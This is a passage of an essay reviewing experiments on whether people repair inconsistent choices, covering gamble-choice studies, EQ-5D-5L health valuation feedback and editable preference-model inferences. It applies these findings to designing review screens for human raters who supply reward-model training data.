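Other details suggest that some revisions involved little thought. People who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether someone checks an answer that springs to mind, changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the independence rule (36 percent against 17). Those who scored above average did both about equally often. People who changed their choices took 28 seconds before their first click, while those who dropped the rule took 41. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that quick answers can also come from strong preferences.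 One participant reported switching the choices that had been hardest to make.

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalyzed the laboratory data and compared each rule with its reverse. People changed their choices reliably more often for the standard rule than for its reverse with only two of the six rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. For the other four, the data don't show that people did more than follow a rule.

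That doesn't mean they broke those four rules on purpose. The reverse of consistency, for instance, was involved in only seven conflicts, too few for a useful comparison. In the laboratory, people dropped independence in only 16 percent of conflicts, which counts against Bayle and colleagues' suggestion that violations of independence are better understood as a rejection of the rule. Their other suggestion fits the data better, that people may not see how a rule about mixtures of gambles applies to their choices, even with the explanation in front of them. Independence, branch independence and dominance all involve such mixtures.

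Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people in the United States, testing only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. Of these, 78 percent accepted the rule and 51 percent accepted its reverse, so at least 29 percent accepted both, although they contradict each other. People who had accepted and broken the standard rule repaired an average of 21 percent of their violations by changing their choices, compared with 7 percent for the reverse. The effect also appeared online, then, but it was much smaller than in the original laboratory group, where the same calculation gives 71 and 17 percent. Raters who do piecework from home may resemble the online group more than they resemble students in a supervised room.

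Nobody has repeated the transitivity test in this way. Bayle and colleagues chose not to, because too few people accept the reversed rule and then break it. They suggest that the closeness of the options matters. When one gamble is clearly the best of three, a cycle probably comes from a lapse of attention that people will recognize, but when the three are close, it may come from real trade-offs. If so, a rater should find it easier to repair a cycle that includes one plainly bad answer than a cycle among three good answers with different strengths.

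### People who never accepted the rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider only if they had first accepted the rule. Their figures on revisions therefore exclude anyone who rejected transitivity at the start, made choices that formed a cycle and would have defended them. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) included such people in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

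Herweg and colleagues tested 237 people, mainly students, at the University of Bonn with four rules, including transitivity. They called the rules "choice assistants" and left out the reversed versions, because a nonsensical rule might make a standard one look better. Participants reviewed all their choices that related to a rule, including those that followed it. Herweg and colleagues point out that the wording on Nielsen and Rehbeck's supposedly neutral screen described people's choices as "inconsistent with" the rule. Their own screen only showed people what they had chosen and which option the assistant would have picked.

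They also used gambles that give people a reason to break the rules. In these three, a random draw decides which column pays.

| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Gamble Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Gamble Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

A person who hates finding out that the other gamble would have paid much more might choose Y over X, to avoid getting €5 when they could have had €14. They might choose Z over Y, to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and X over Z, to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. These choices form a cycle, but each has a reason, much like the choices of a rater who judges one pair on accuracy and another on safety. In an earlier experiment with similar gambles, 21 of 100 people made exactly this cycle.

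In Bonn, 68 percent of participants accepted transitivity, compared with 83 percent in Ohio. Herweg and colleagues classified a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting and following the rule, as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it, and as ambiguous otherwise. Across the four rules, about 70 percent of the clear cases were intentional. For transitivity, the figure was 73 percent (30 of 41).

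Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from which participants are counted. When Herweg and colleagues kept only the people who had accepted transitivity at the start, the share of violations that were intentional fell from 73 to 43 percent. Sorting Nielsen and Rehbeck's transitivity conflicts the same way gives 27 mistakes and two intentional violations, or 7 percent intentional. The remaining gap could come from the wording, the choice of gambles, the joint review of all choices, or chance, since there are so few cases. The layout of the gambles is probably not the cause, because another 112 participants saw them in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, which doesn't show what the other gamble would have paid, and 83 percent of their clear violations of transitivity were intentional.

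"Intentional" may be too strong a word for some of these violations. In about 71 percent of the intentional violations across the four rules, the person had declined the rule at the start and never changed their mind about it. They may have been standing by a considered view, but declining a rule meant only that they preferred to make the choice themselves. Someone who agrees with transitivity and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to hand over the decision, and would count as an intentional violator if they later clicked through the review without changing anything.

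Neither experiment measures how many people would defend a cycle. Nielsen and Rehbeck leave out the people most likely to defend one, while Herweg and colleagues count some who may never have thought about the cycle. A direct question, such as "Do you want to keep these three choices as they are?", would be more informative than either classification.

### Students who reconsidered their retirement plans

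Benjamin and colleagues came closer to asking that question. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices between retirement investments that would provide a yearly income from age 65. The students faced the same decision in several forms. For example, they might choose between two gambles that each played out in two steps, and separately between the same gambles with the steps combined.

If a student chose differently in two forms of the same decision, the researchers showed both choices together and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices or whether the choices should be the same. They never presented a rule. Students who wanted the choices to be the same picked which one to keep, but could still leave both alone or switch both. Students also reviewed a random quarter of the pairs in which they had already been consistent. These placebo pairs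 showed how often people change their answers just because someone asks.

The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised only 1.9 percent of the placebo pairs, compared with 46.0 percent of the inconsistent pairs and 72.9 percent of the cycles. The next table shows how common each problem was at the start of the first session and at the end of the second, as a share of the cases in which it could have occurred.

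| Type of inconsistency | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles | 38.1% | 5.3% |
| Different choices in two forms of a decision, all types | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Two-step gambles and the same gambles combined | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| Choices that depend on an option the student had already turned down | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The last row is the exception. Some students chose differently at a later step depending on whether they had given up a safe investment to reach it. Reviewing those choices did not make the pattern less common, so it may be part of what some students want.

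The 73 percent for cycles shows that most students could produce a ranking when asked, which is weaker than showing that they thought one of their choices was wrong. Students with a cycle read that the researchers "could not figure out how to rank these" options, and the screen invited them to number the options from best to worst, which automatically removed the cycle. They could tick a box to refuse, but there was no placebo version of this screen. Just before making the choices, the students had read about a game-show winner whose preferences among three prizes formed a cycle, and 54 percent could imagine feeling the same way about some choices.

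The students' reasons partly support the idea that they were correcting errors. When they revised an inconsistent pair, they said in 46 percent of their answers that they had made a mistake the first time, and in 38 percent that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. A developer who wants to know what a rater thought of an answer would welcome the first kind of revision, but the second kind may record a preference that the review created. In only 1 percent of answers did students say they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, though people who feel this pressure may not notice it or admit it.

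Most of the reduction in cycles didn't last. Students had an average of 1.1 cycles when they began the first session and 0.1 when they finished it, but they began the second session with 0.8. Reconsidering fixed the choices students reviewed but did little to teach them to avoid cycles, so a developer shouldn't expect one review to make a rater's later judgments coherent.

The revised choices were also only slightly more stable. Among students who saw the same amounts of money both times, the initial choices in the two sessions matched 72.5 percent of the time and the final choices matched 77.7 percent. Benjamin and colleagues take this increase as a sign that students were approaching the same preferences each time, but it is modest compared with the steep fall in contradictions within each session.

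### What happened to risk aversion

Benjamin and colleagues also tested whether reconsidering made people more or less cautious. They fitted a model in which each student has a level of risk aversion and makes random errors around it. The typical level was about 0.67, where 0 means caring only about the average payoff and higher numbers mean more caution. The typical level did not change detectably over the two sessions, but the variance of the errors fell by about 70 percent.

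The students chose the riskier investments slightly more often as they went on. The model can explain this without any change in preferences. Most students had low enough risk aversion to favor the riskier options in these questions, so many of their safe choices were errors, and those errors became rarer. This explanation depends on the model being right. The model defines every departure from its predictions as an error, so it can't be used as evidence that the departures were errors.

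Something similar could happen with a reward model. If raters settle contradictions in favor of the ranking they already lean toward, the answer they favor wins more of the recorded comparisons and the gap between the fitted scores grows. The model's predictions would look more certain even though no rater had changed their mind about which answer is better.

### Trying to persuade people

Unlike the researchers in the experiments described so far, earlier researchers argued for the rules, with mixed results. Benjamin and colleagues recount that in 1968 MacCrimmon spent about half an hour discussing rules of choice with business executives who had already made some decisions. Most of their choices followed the rules, either from the start or after the discussion, but later researchers worried that the experimenter had swayed the executives.

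In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested the axiom that had led Savage to reverse his own choice. Under this axiom, outcomes that two options share should not affect the choice between them. The researchers explained the case for the axiom to people who had broken it, and few changed their choices. The experiment had only 29 participants and no real payments. In a second experiment, people read arguments for and against the axiom before they chose. They rated the argument against it as more convincing, yet in Allais's problem most of them made choices that followed the axiom.

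Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test in 2024 with real payments and more people. According to Herweg and colleagues, Humphrey and Kruse challenged each person's earlier choices with an argument about that particular situation, and people often kept choices that broke the axiom. The argument against the axiom also persuaded some people, so violations didn't fall overall.

These findings conflict less with Nielsen and Rehbeck's than the papers' conclusions suggest. Savage's axiom is close to Nielsen and Rehbeck's independence rule, and in their experiment, too, people changed their choices in only about a third of conflicts with that rule and left almost half unresolved. Transitivity did much better in the same experiment. Benjamin and colleagues had more success with independence after breaking it into smaller parts that students could check by comparing two choices side by side. Many people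 may not be able to tell what the full axiom requires. Others may understand it and still disagree, and presenting only one side's argument can't show which group someone is in. A developer who shows raters only the argument for consistency may get more consistent data without finding out what the raters prefer.

### A screen for raters

Before any labeling, a developer could ask each rater something like "If you prefer A to B and B to C, may we record A over C without asking you?" This is Nielsen and Rehbeck's first stage in everyday terms. The answer matters because software that assumes transitivity fills in the third choice anyway. A rater who refuses may be judging different pairs by different standards, but some people will refuse only because they like to decide for themselves, so the developer should ask why.

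When a cycle appears, the screen should show all three choices and the person's answers. It could read: "You preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. What would you like to do?" Benjamin and colleagues regret writing that students chose one way in one question "but" another way in the next, because "but" hints at an error. They recommend "and" instead. For the same reason, the screen should avoid words like "inconsistent" and "correct".

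The rater could then pick one of these:

- Change one or more of the choices.
- Keep all three, because different things mattered in different pairs.
- Mark some of the answers as about equally good.
- Skip this one, because I can't decide.

Requiring raters to pick an option, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did online, separates those who defend a cycle from those who click past it. The option to mark answers as equal matters because students who kept their inconsistent pairs cited indifference a quarter of the time. Without that option, an indifferent rater has to invent a preference or leave a cycle that looks deliberate.

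Some of the screens should show three choices that are already consistent. Otherwise raters will soon work out that the screen appears only when they have contradicted themselves, and even careful wording will read as an accusation. Researchers can also use the consistent cases to measure how often raters change their answers just because they were asked to reconsider.

The developer should also limit how many cycles each rater reviews. A rater can easily produce 40 in a few hundred linked comparisons. The Ohio students faced six conflicts on average, each involving short descriptions of gambles, and may already have been getting tired. Rereading three chatbot answers takes far longer, so it would be better to show a rater five or six cycles at the end of a session than all 40.

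## Letting respondents repair or remove inconsistent answers

Implication feedback is already routine in health valuation. When researchers survey a country's population about how good or bad different states of health would be, their software shows each respondent the ranking that their answers imply. Respondents are members of the public doing an unfamiliar and tiring task, so they may resemble raters more than students choosing between gambles do. But they can only withdraw an answer, not change it, which makes the results harder to interpret.

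These surveys use the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire that describes health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each dimension has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, which gives 3,125 possible states. A "value set" gives each state a number, where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. NICE, which advises on whether treatments are worth their cost to Britain's National Health Service, uses such numbers to compare medicines. It advised against an earlier value set for England after independent reviewers raised concerns about the data and the model, according to its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026). The replacement, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), draws on 1,200 interviews and leaves out every value that participants said they would reconsider. NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it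 will adopt the new set, the drug industry association ABPI reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*.

### Trading years of life for health

In a time trade-off, an interviewer asks someone to compare living for ten years with severe pain and moderate trouble walking, and then dying, with living a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the person finds the two equally good. If that happens at six years, the health state's value is 6/10, or 0.6.

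Some states seem worse than being dead, so the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. A person who finds this 20-year life only as good as four years in full health gives the state a value of (4 − 10)/10, or −0.6. The lowest possible value is −1.

Now suppose the same person values a second state, identical to the first except for severe anxiety, at 0.7. Yang, van Busschbach and colleagues (2017), in *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states*, define an inconsistency as a higher value for a logically worse state, meaning one that is worse on at least one dimension and no better on any. The person may have answered several other questions in between and never compared the two states directly. As with a cycle, either answer could be mistaken.

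### The feedback module

The EuroQol Group, which maintains the questionnaire, introduced a standard interview protocol in 2012. In the first studies, about 20 percent of people valued at least one health state below the worst state, which has every dimension at its most extreme level. In *Overview, Update, and Lessons Learned From the International EQ-5D-5L Valuation Work*, Stolk, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) attribute some of these problems to the interviews. Some interviewers never explained the questions about states worse than being dead, and some people seem to have declared two lives equally good early so they could finish sooner.

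EuroQol first added practice questions and began monitoring interviewers. It then added the feedback module, which works like this:

1. The respondent values ten states, one at a time.
2. The software ranks the states by those values, with the highest at the top and ties side by side. Color shows which states the person rated worse than being dead.
3. The respondent looks over the ranking and clicks on any state that seems to be in the wrong place.
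4. The software records the click but doesn't ask for a new value. Researchers normally leave the flagged answers out when they calculate the value set.

Respondents use the screen to check the order of the states, not their numerical values. Someone who agrees that a state belongs in fourth place has not necessarily agreed that it is worth 0.6. Respondents also can't indicate where a flagged state should go, so the data show that they rejected an answer but not what they believe instead.

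### What happened to the inconsistencies

Three studies report how many people had at least one inconsistency before and after they removed answers.

| Sample | Respondents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong value set | 1,014 | 28.3% | 19.2% |
| Crossover study, Netherlands | 404 | 17.8% | 10.6% |
| Crossover study, Hong Kong | 403 | 31.8% | 22.3% |
| German pilot, test group | 100 | 13% | 6% |

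The first row comes from Wong, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the Use of a Feedback Module to Model EQ-5D-5L Health States*. The paper reports that 84 percent of the people who removed answers cleared their inconsistencies, but that figure includes 193 people who had none to begin with. In the paper's detailed counts, 147 people had an inconsistency and removed at least one answer, and 92 of them (63 percent) ended with none. Another 140 people had an inconsistency and removed nothing.

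The crossover study is Wong, Shah and colleagues (2017), *Evaluation of Split Version and Feedback Module on the Improvement of Time*. Its interviewers switched between two versions of the time trade-off questions, one of which moved the states worse than being dead into a separate block. The crossover did not test feedback, and the feedback figures only compare answers before and after removal. The two Hong Kong studies share several researchers, and some respondents may appear in both rows.

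*Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L with composite time trade-off* (Ludwig, Graf von der Schulenburg and Greiner, 2017) reports the German pilot, in which 200 people were randomly assigned to the existing interview or a modified one. The modified interview added the feedback module, a separate block for states worse than being dead, and a preliminary task of ranking the states on cards, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of feedback. Of the 100 people who had the modified interview, 40 removed at least one answer. They removed 67 of the group's 1,000 answers, and the share of inconsistent answers fell from 1.4 to 0.7 percent.

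Most of the Germans who returned a questionnaire afterwards liked the chance to review their answers. One explained, "I could not remember all of my previous answers". The review took a little over three minutes on average. The interviewers found it useful too, but said some people needed strong encouragement to look at the ranking again.

### Why removal almost guarantees a fall

Removing an answer can eliminate a contradiction but never create one. If everyone removed nine of their ten answers, no inconsistencies would remain, but the data would be nearly worthless. Inconsistency is therefore almost certain to fall when respondents remove answers, and the fall doesn't show that the remaining answers are any better.

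For example, in Germany, 6 percent of the test group had valued some other state below the worst one before the review. Afterwards, the figure was 1.08 percent, which matches one person in 93. Apparently seven people had removed their answer about the worst state, so they were counted as neither consistent nor inconsistent. People removed that state most often, and it also sets the bottom of the scale.

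Still, people weren't removing answers at random. If just two of someone's ten answers contradict each other, removing one answer at random would clear the contradiction 20 percent of the time. In Hong Kong, 58 people had one inconsistent state and removed exactly one answer, and 38 of them (66 percent) cleared the inconsistency. Many people therefore found the problem, even though the screen showed them only a ranking.

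People also removed answers that broke no rule. Of the 340 people in Hong Kong who removed at least one answer, 57 percent had no inconsistencies. No logical rule determines whether severe pain is worse than being unable to wash or dress, but a person can see how their answers ranked the two and disagree. Catching such answers may be the module's best use, but a count of inconsistencies doesn't measure it. Some people may have removed answers only because they felt they ought to click on something, and there is no way to tell without a second answer to the same question.

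### The effect on the final values

Removing the flagged answers made little difference to the values. In Germany, average values didn't change significantly. *Valuation of the EQ-5D-3L in Jordan*, which used an older, three-level version of the questionnaire, found that leaving out the flagged answers did not change its modeling results.

The Hong Kong researchers calculated their value set with and without the flagged answers. Removing them lowered the value of the worst state from −0.803 to −0.864 and raised the values of the five mildest states by between 0.002 and 0.006. This widened the scale slightly at both ends, as one would expect if some of the removed answers were careless. Careless answers can hardly undervalue the worst state or overvalue a very mild one, so their errors pull both values toward the middle. The model also fitted slightly better, but this is again weak evidence,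 because removing answers that disagree with the rest usually improves the fit whether or not they were mistakes.

Removing inconsistent answers also doesn't ensure that the pooled results make sense. In *Estimating the EQ-5D-5L value set for the Philippines*, respondents flagged 11.6 percent of their answers, compared with about 5 percent in Hong Kong. Some models fitted to the remaining answers still implied that moderate trouble walking was less bad than slight trouble.

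Another risk is that the module changes whose views count. In Hong Kong, 41 percent of people with a degree or other post-secondary education removed at least one answer, compared with 25 percent of those with primary schooling or less. Among people who had been seriously ill, 25 percent removed answers, compared with 37 percent of others. Wong, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues suggest that people with greater cognitive skill make more use of the module, though they did not measure skill directly. People who have been ill may also just be surer of their answers. A developer who offers raters a similar screen should check whether the removed judgments come mostly from certain raters or concern certain topics.

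### Asking for a new answer

Lenert, Sturley and Rupnow (2003), in *Toward Improved Methods for Measurement of Utility*, tested a program on 563 internet users. When someone rated a more impaired state as more desirable than a less impaired one, the program gave them a chance to correct it. These errors affected 17 percent of ratings. People who had made only one or two errors had a 75 percent chance of repairing them. Students resolved a similar share of transitivity conflicts by changing their choices between gambles.

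In the Hong Kong value set, 236 people had one or two inconsistent states, and only 31 percent of them cleared everything by removing answers. The populations and tasks differ, but part of the gap probably comes from what the programs asked people to do. Lenert's program looked for errors and prompted people to repair them, while the EQ-5D-5L module leaves people to search a list of ten descriptions. Prompting people about particular errors catches more errors but also puts more pressure on them to comply, so some of the 75 percent may reflect obedience.

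Lenert and colleagues also compared the values people gave, which is more informative than counting the errors that remain. People who repaired their errors ended up with values similar to those of people who had made no apparent errors, while those who refused gave lower values to the best state and higher values to the worst. Lenert and colleagues conclude that the repairs worked, and that including people who fail to repair their answers may bias the average.

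The first conclusion is plausible, although people who repair errors may have resembled the error-free group from the start. The second is weaker. Suppose two people give answers that each contain a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A person who thinks two states differ by 0.3 will put them in the wrong order about 2 percent of the time, while a person who thinks they differ by 0.05 will do so about 36 percent of the time. So people who honestly see little difference between states will make more errors, and may see little point in repairing them. If an analyst filters these people out, the average gap between good and bad states will look larger than the public thinks it is.

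A new answer can also introduce its own bias. In *What is it going to be, TTO or SG?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2020), 119 students valued five health states using both the time trade-off and the standard gamble. The standard gamble asks what chance of full health, with immediate death as the alternative, would be as good as living in the state for certain. The program then placed each state's two values on a scale from dead to full health. The students chose the value that better represented the state and could adjust it.

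The students chose the time trade-off value more often, which Lipman and colleagues took as support for that method, but they also tended to pick whichever value was lower. They chose the time trade-off value 70 percent of the time when it was lower, and the standard gamble value 63 percent of the time when that was lower. They adjusted 56 percent of the values they had picked, mostly downward. Their final values contained fewer inconsistencies than either original set.

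This could mean that both methods overstate how good poor health is, but it could equally be an effect of the display. Lipman and colleagues acknowledge that their screen resembled a rating scale, and that rating scales usually produce lower values than the other two methods. The students were now placing a mark on a line instead of trading years or chances of survival. A repair made this way may reflect how people use the new scale and be little help in identifying which of their first answers was wrong.

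### Designs that escape the problem

A better test would have respondents value the flagged states again, along with some they hadn't flagged, without seeing their earlier numbers. Only a random half of the sample would see the ranking before this second round. New answers can contradict each other as easily as the old ones, so a lower rate of inconsistency among those who saw the ranking would be evidence that it helped. Changes in the values of unflagged states would show how much answers drift anyway.

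The EQ-5D-5L interview already collects data that researchers could use for another test of whether removing flagged answers helps. After the feedback module, each person sees seven pairs of states and says which state in each pair is better. Neither state in a pair is logically worse than the other, so these choices measure something other than adherence to the rule. Researchers could fit one set of values with the flagged answers and one without them, and see which set predicts the choices better. In Hong Kong, researchers used the choices to help calculate the value set, so they couldn't also use them as an independent check on it.

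### What a labeling team should copy

The ranking screen is worth copying. After scoring eight replies to a prompt one at a time, a rater could see them sorted by score and flag any that look out of place. The screen shouldn't point out contradictions at first, because raters may object to parts of the ranking that involve no contradiction. The program could then show any remaining contradictions and record the rater's changes at each stage separately.

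The ban on new answers suits health surveys better than it suits preference data. In Hong Kong, about 100 people valued each of the moderately severe states, so losing 5 percent of the answers did little harm. But if only one rater has judged a reply, removing that judgment leaves no data on that reply. Raters will probably also flag the replies that were hardest to judge, so a reward model trained on the rest would learn mainly from easy cases. If the developer tested it on similarly cleaned data, it would look more accurate than it is.

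Repair should therefore be the default. The program should repeat the question to the rater in its original form, and keep the old answer, the flag and the new answer. Removal makes sense when the rater says they can't judge the reply, or when many other raters have judged it and another answer would add little. The developer should also fit the reward model with and without the flagged judgments, as the Hong Kong researchers did with their value set, to find out whether the clean-up matters.

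It would be wise to check the instructions before building any of this. In the first wave of health surveys, about 20 percent of people valued some state below the worst state. In the German pilot, the figure was 6 percent in both groups before anyone had reviewed a ranking. The German sample was unusually well educated, which may explain part of the difference, but by then EuroQol had also added practice questions and a rule for interviewers. If four or more of an interviewer's first ten interviews showed warning signs, such as ten valuations in under five minutes, the interviewer had to retrain. Interviewers who still fell short after ten more interviews could lose the job, and the researchers would then discard their data.

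## Showing raters what a preference model infers from their choices

The ranking screen in a health survey shows people the order of their answers. A program can also estimate why they answered as they did. From 200 comparisons of chatbot answers, for example, it might estimate that brevity counts for twice as much as accuracy in a rater's choices. If this surprises the rater, they may have judged carelessly and should judge differently in future. But their choices may also have been sensible and the estimate wrong, perhaps because the more accurate answers happened to be short. In that case, the estimate should change.

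Psychologists have mostly used such feedback to try to change the judge. In recent work on AI training, researchers have let people correct the estimate or taught them to choose in the way the preference model assumes.

### Showing people their own weights

*Cognitive Feedback in GDSS* (Sengupta and Te'eni, 1993), a study of software for group decisions, defines cognitive feedback as information about a person's decision strategy and how accurately they apply it. Outcome feedback, by contrast, is information about how accurate their decisions were. In the paper's example, managers rate job applicants based on work experience, test scores and education. A regression on a manager's past ratings gives a weight for each factor. A manager who meant to weight the three equally might learn that test scores had counted for more than the other two together.

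In this literature, cognitive feedback often includes more than the person's own weights. A 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor divided it into information about the task (such as how well test scores predict performance), the person (such as the weights they used), and how the two are related. The review suggested that information about the task was what improved people's judgments.

Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, tested this with 133 undergraduates who predicted how many games baseball teams would win. A week later, the students received one of four combinations of feedback, or none, and made the predictions again. Those given information about the task did better than those given no feedback. Those given only information about their own judgments did no better than those given no feedback,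 and adding this information to the task information brought no further improvement. Yet the groups did not differ in how helpful and understandable they rated the feedback.

*Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* (Balzer, Hammer and colleagues, 1994), a replication with 323 students, again found that people needed task information to improve. It made little difference whether the feedback came as numbers or graphs, so a better chart of a rater's weights is unlikely to make showing them those weights effective.

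*Determinants of linear judgment* pools results from many experiments of this kind. In 163 tasks with measurements before and after practice, the correlation between people's judgments and the true outcomes rose by an average of 0.18. After adjusting for starting performance and type of task, the analysis found that people who received task information improved more in how well and how consistently they weighted the evidence. It found no evidence that cognitive or outcome feedback helped. These findings agree with the two randomized studies but are weaker evidence, because they come from comparing experiments that differed in many ways.

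The result makes sense, because a student who learns that they rely mostly on a team's batting still doesn't know whether they rely on it too much or too little.

### Steadier judgments

Seeing their own weights may still help people apply them consistently. Sengupta and Te'eni call this consistency cognitive control. Earlier research had found that people who adopt a colleague's strategy tend to lose control for a while, because they stop relying on their old cues before they use the new ones systematically. In Sengupta and Te'eni's experiment, 15 three-person groups received feedback on screen and 15 did not. The groups with feedback kept more control as their strategies converged.

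Low control is a kind of misfit, so it can occur without incoherence. A manager who cares about education only when an applicant has no work experience follows a reasonable rule, but a weighted average of the three cues can't represent it.

When the formula is roughly right, applying it consistently makes judgments more accurate. In a simple case, the correlation between a person's judgments and the truth is the product of three numbers: how well their weights match the right ones, how consistently they apply them, and how predictable the outcome is. If all three are 0.8, the correlation is about 0.51. A program that applied the same person's weights with perfect consistency would reach 0.64. In every category of task that *Determinants of linear judgment* compares, such a program would on average be more accurate than the person it imitates, though the paper cautions that a proper test needs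 fresh data.

A developer might therefore gain more by using a rater's fitted weights than by showing them to the rater. But this works only if the formula includes what the rater cares about, and often only the rater can tell whether it does.

People may also like feedback that doesn't improve their performance. In *You May Feel Better Off Than You Are* (Huguenard and Ballou, 2001), 123 students each assigned 1,008 trays of mail to sorting machines in a simulation. After each decision, one group saw how closely it matched a rule they had learned. They missed the deadline for an average of 98.9 trays, compared with 98.4 for students who saw only their running total of missed trays. Yet they rated the software 5.08 out of 7, compared with 4.48. Another group, which was shown which mail to sort next, missed only 72.6 trays and rated the software about the same, at 5.25. The rule came from the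 researchers and not from the students' own decisions, so the study did not test showing people their own weights.

In baseball, the correct weights exist whether or not anyone knows them. The same is true of fact-checking, where an expert can show a rater which errors they missed. But when raters choose which film they would rather watch, or which of two apologies sounds kinder to them, the only correct weights are their own. The purpose of feedback is then to find out whether the program has inferred those weights correctly.

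### Inferences that people can edit

*From Weights to Words* describes a way to show raters what a preference model infers from their choices. Any two options differ in many ways, so a single choice gives little evidence of why the rater made it. Someone who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably wanted smaller classes, but Brown also comes first alphabetically, and nothing in a standard preference model favors one explanation over the other. The researchers use a language model to narrow the explanations to ones people would recognize.

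1. For each of 100 pairs of options, the language model proposes five reasons to choose each side.
2. It condenses the reasons into a short list of qualities. For moral dilemmas these include privacy, tradition and moral integrity, and for films they include humor, suspense and emotional depth.
3. It compares options on each quality, with about 30 comparisons per option, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into scores.
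4. A regression links the scores to the 4,096 numbers that another AI model uses to represent each option's text. The program can then calculate how much any two options differ on each quality.

The researchers tested the method online with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films, using ten qualities in each case. Each person made 20 choices. The researchers asked the first group "Which action is more ethical or understandable?" and the second "Which movie would you rather watch right now?" About a third of the participants, picked at random, only made choices.

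The other groups also saw three inferences from each choice, about the qualities on which the two options differed most. An inference might read "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity." One group could affirm or remove each inference, and another could move it to any of five levels, which for films ranged from "prefer to skip" to "love".

The program draws each inference from a single choice. If the chosen film has far more action than the other one, the program suggests that the person loves action, even if they chose the film for the jokes. It uses the size of the difference between the films as a crude guess at how strongly the person feels, but the person can correct the guess at once.

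### How an edit changes the fit

Each level has a number. The actual numbers vary by quality, but suppose they are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for action. After four choices, the program has suggested that someone loves action (2), likes it (1), likes it (1) and isn't into it (−1). The table shows how different responses to the first suggestion change the average.

| Response to "You love action intensity" | Values | Average |
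|---|---|---|
| Affirm | 2, 1, 1, −1 | 0.75 |
| Remove | 0, 1, 1, −1 | 0.25 |
| Change to "prefer to skip" | −2, 1, 1, −1 | −0.25 |

When a person removes an inference, it counts as indifference to that attribute. Someone who removes "You love action intensity" because they can't stand action films has no way to report that dislike unless they are in the group that can change the level.

The program then rescales the ten averages so that, taken together, they are as large as the weights it would fit from the choices alone. Finally, it finds the weights θ that minimize

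−Σ log P(choice) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is small when the weights predict the person's choices well. The second penalizes extreme weights. The third pulls the weights toward θ̄, the rescaled averages from the edits, with a strength set by μ. When μ is zero, the edits have no effect.

For a single quality, the result is roughly a weighted average. If the choices suggest a weight of 1.0, the edits suggest 0.2, and μ is as strong as the evidence from the choices, the fitted weight is about 0.6. As choices accumulate, their evidence grows and the edits matter less. This happened in the researchers' data, where edits helped most after a handful of choices and the fits with and without edits later became more alike.

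Because of the rescaling, the person can use edits to change how much one quality matters relative to another, but not to show that they feel less strongly about everything. A quality that never appears on the screen gets an average of zero, so the third term pulls its weight toward indifference even though the person has said nothing about it.

### Better predictions and better-liked summaries

To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted the weights to all but one of a person's choices, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for each choice. The table compares fits with and without the edits for the same people. It also shows, on a six-point scale, how strongly people preferred a summary of their priorities based on the edited fit. Positive numbers favor the edited version.

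| What people could do | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Preference for edited summary, dilemmas | Preference for edited summary, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Change the level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |

The three gains in accuracy are statistically significant and the small loss is not. A 4.5-point gain means just under one more correct prediction in every 20.

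The list of qualities improved accuracy more than the edits did. Among people who only made choices, a model fitted with the ten named qualities was 8.1 points more accurate on dilemmas and 6.8 points more accurate on films than one fitted with ten random directions in the data. Random directions are a weak baseline, but the named qualities also did at least as well as the ten directions along which the options varied most. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit without asking raters for anything beyond their choices.

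On dilemmas, the gap between changing levels and affirming or removing inferences could be due to chance. The 3.3-point advantage of changing levels on films is less likely to be, and may arise because people have strong dislikes in films, which they can't record by removing an inference. When the researchers simulated participants who edited accurately apart from occasional slips, changing levels gained 5.7 points on dilemmas, compared with 3.7 for affirming or removing. Real participants gained more from affirming or removing, and the researchers suggest that people may systematically overstate or understate some qualities.

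The researchers chose the settings behind these gains after the experiment, by testing them on other participants. The settings used during the experiment gave more weight to the edits. With those settings, affirming or removing gained 1.8 points on dilemmas and 0.1 on films, while changing levels gained 1.1 on dilemmas and 0.5 on films. Only the 1.8-point gain was statistically significant.

The summaries people judged came from those live settings, so on films, both editing groups clearly preferred summaries from a fit that was hardly any better at predicting their choices. Someone who has just told a program that they dislike suspense will naturally prefer a summary that puts suspense near the bottom. The summary may capture something true that 20 pairs of films didn't test, or the person may just recognize their own edits.

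Each participant also rated the accuracy of two predictions about further pairs, one from each fit. Participants tended to rate the prediction from the edited fit higher, but two ratings per person add little to the accuracy figures.

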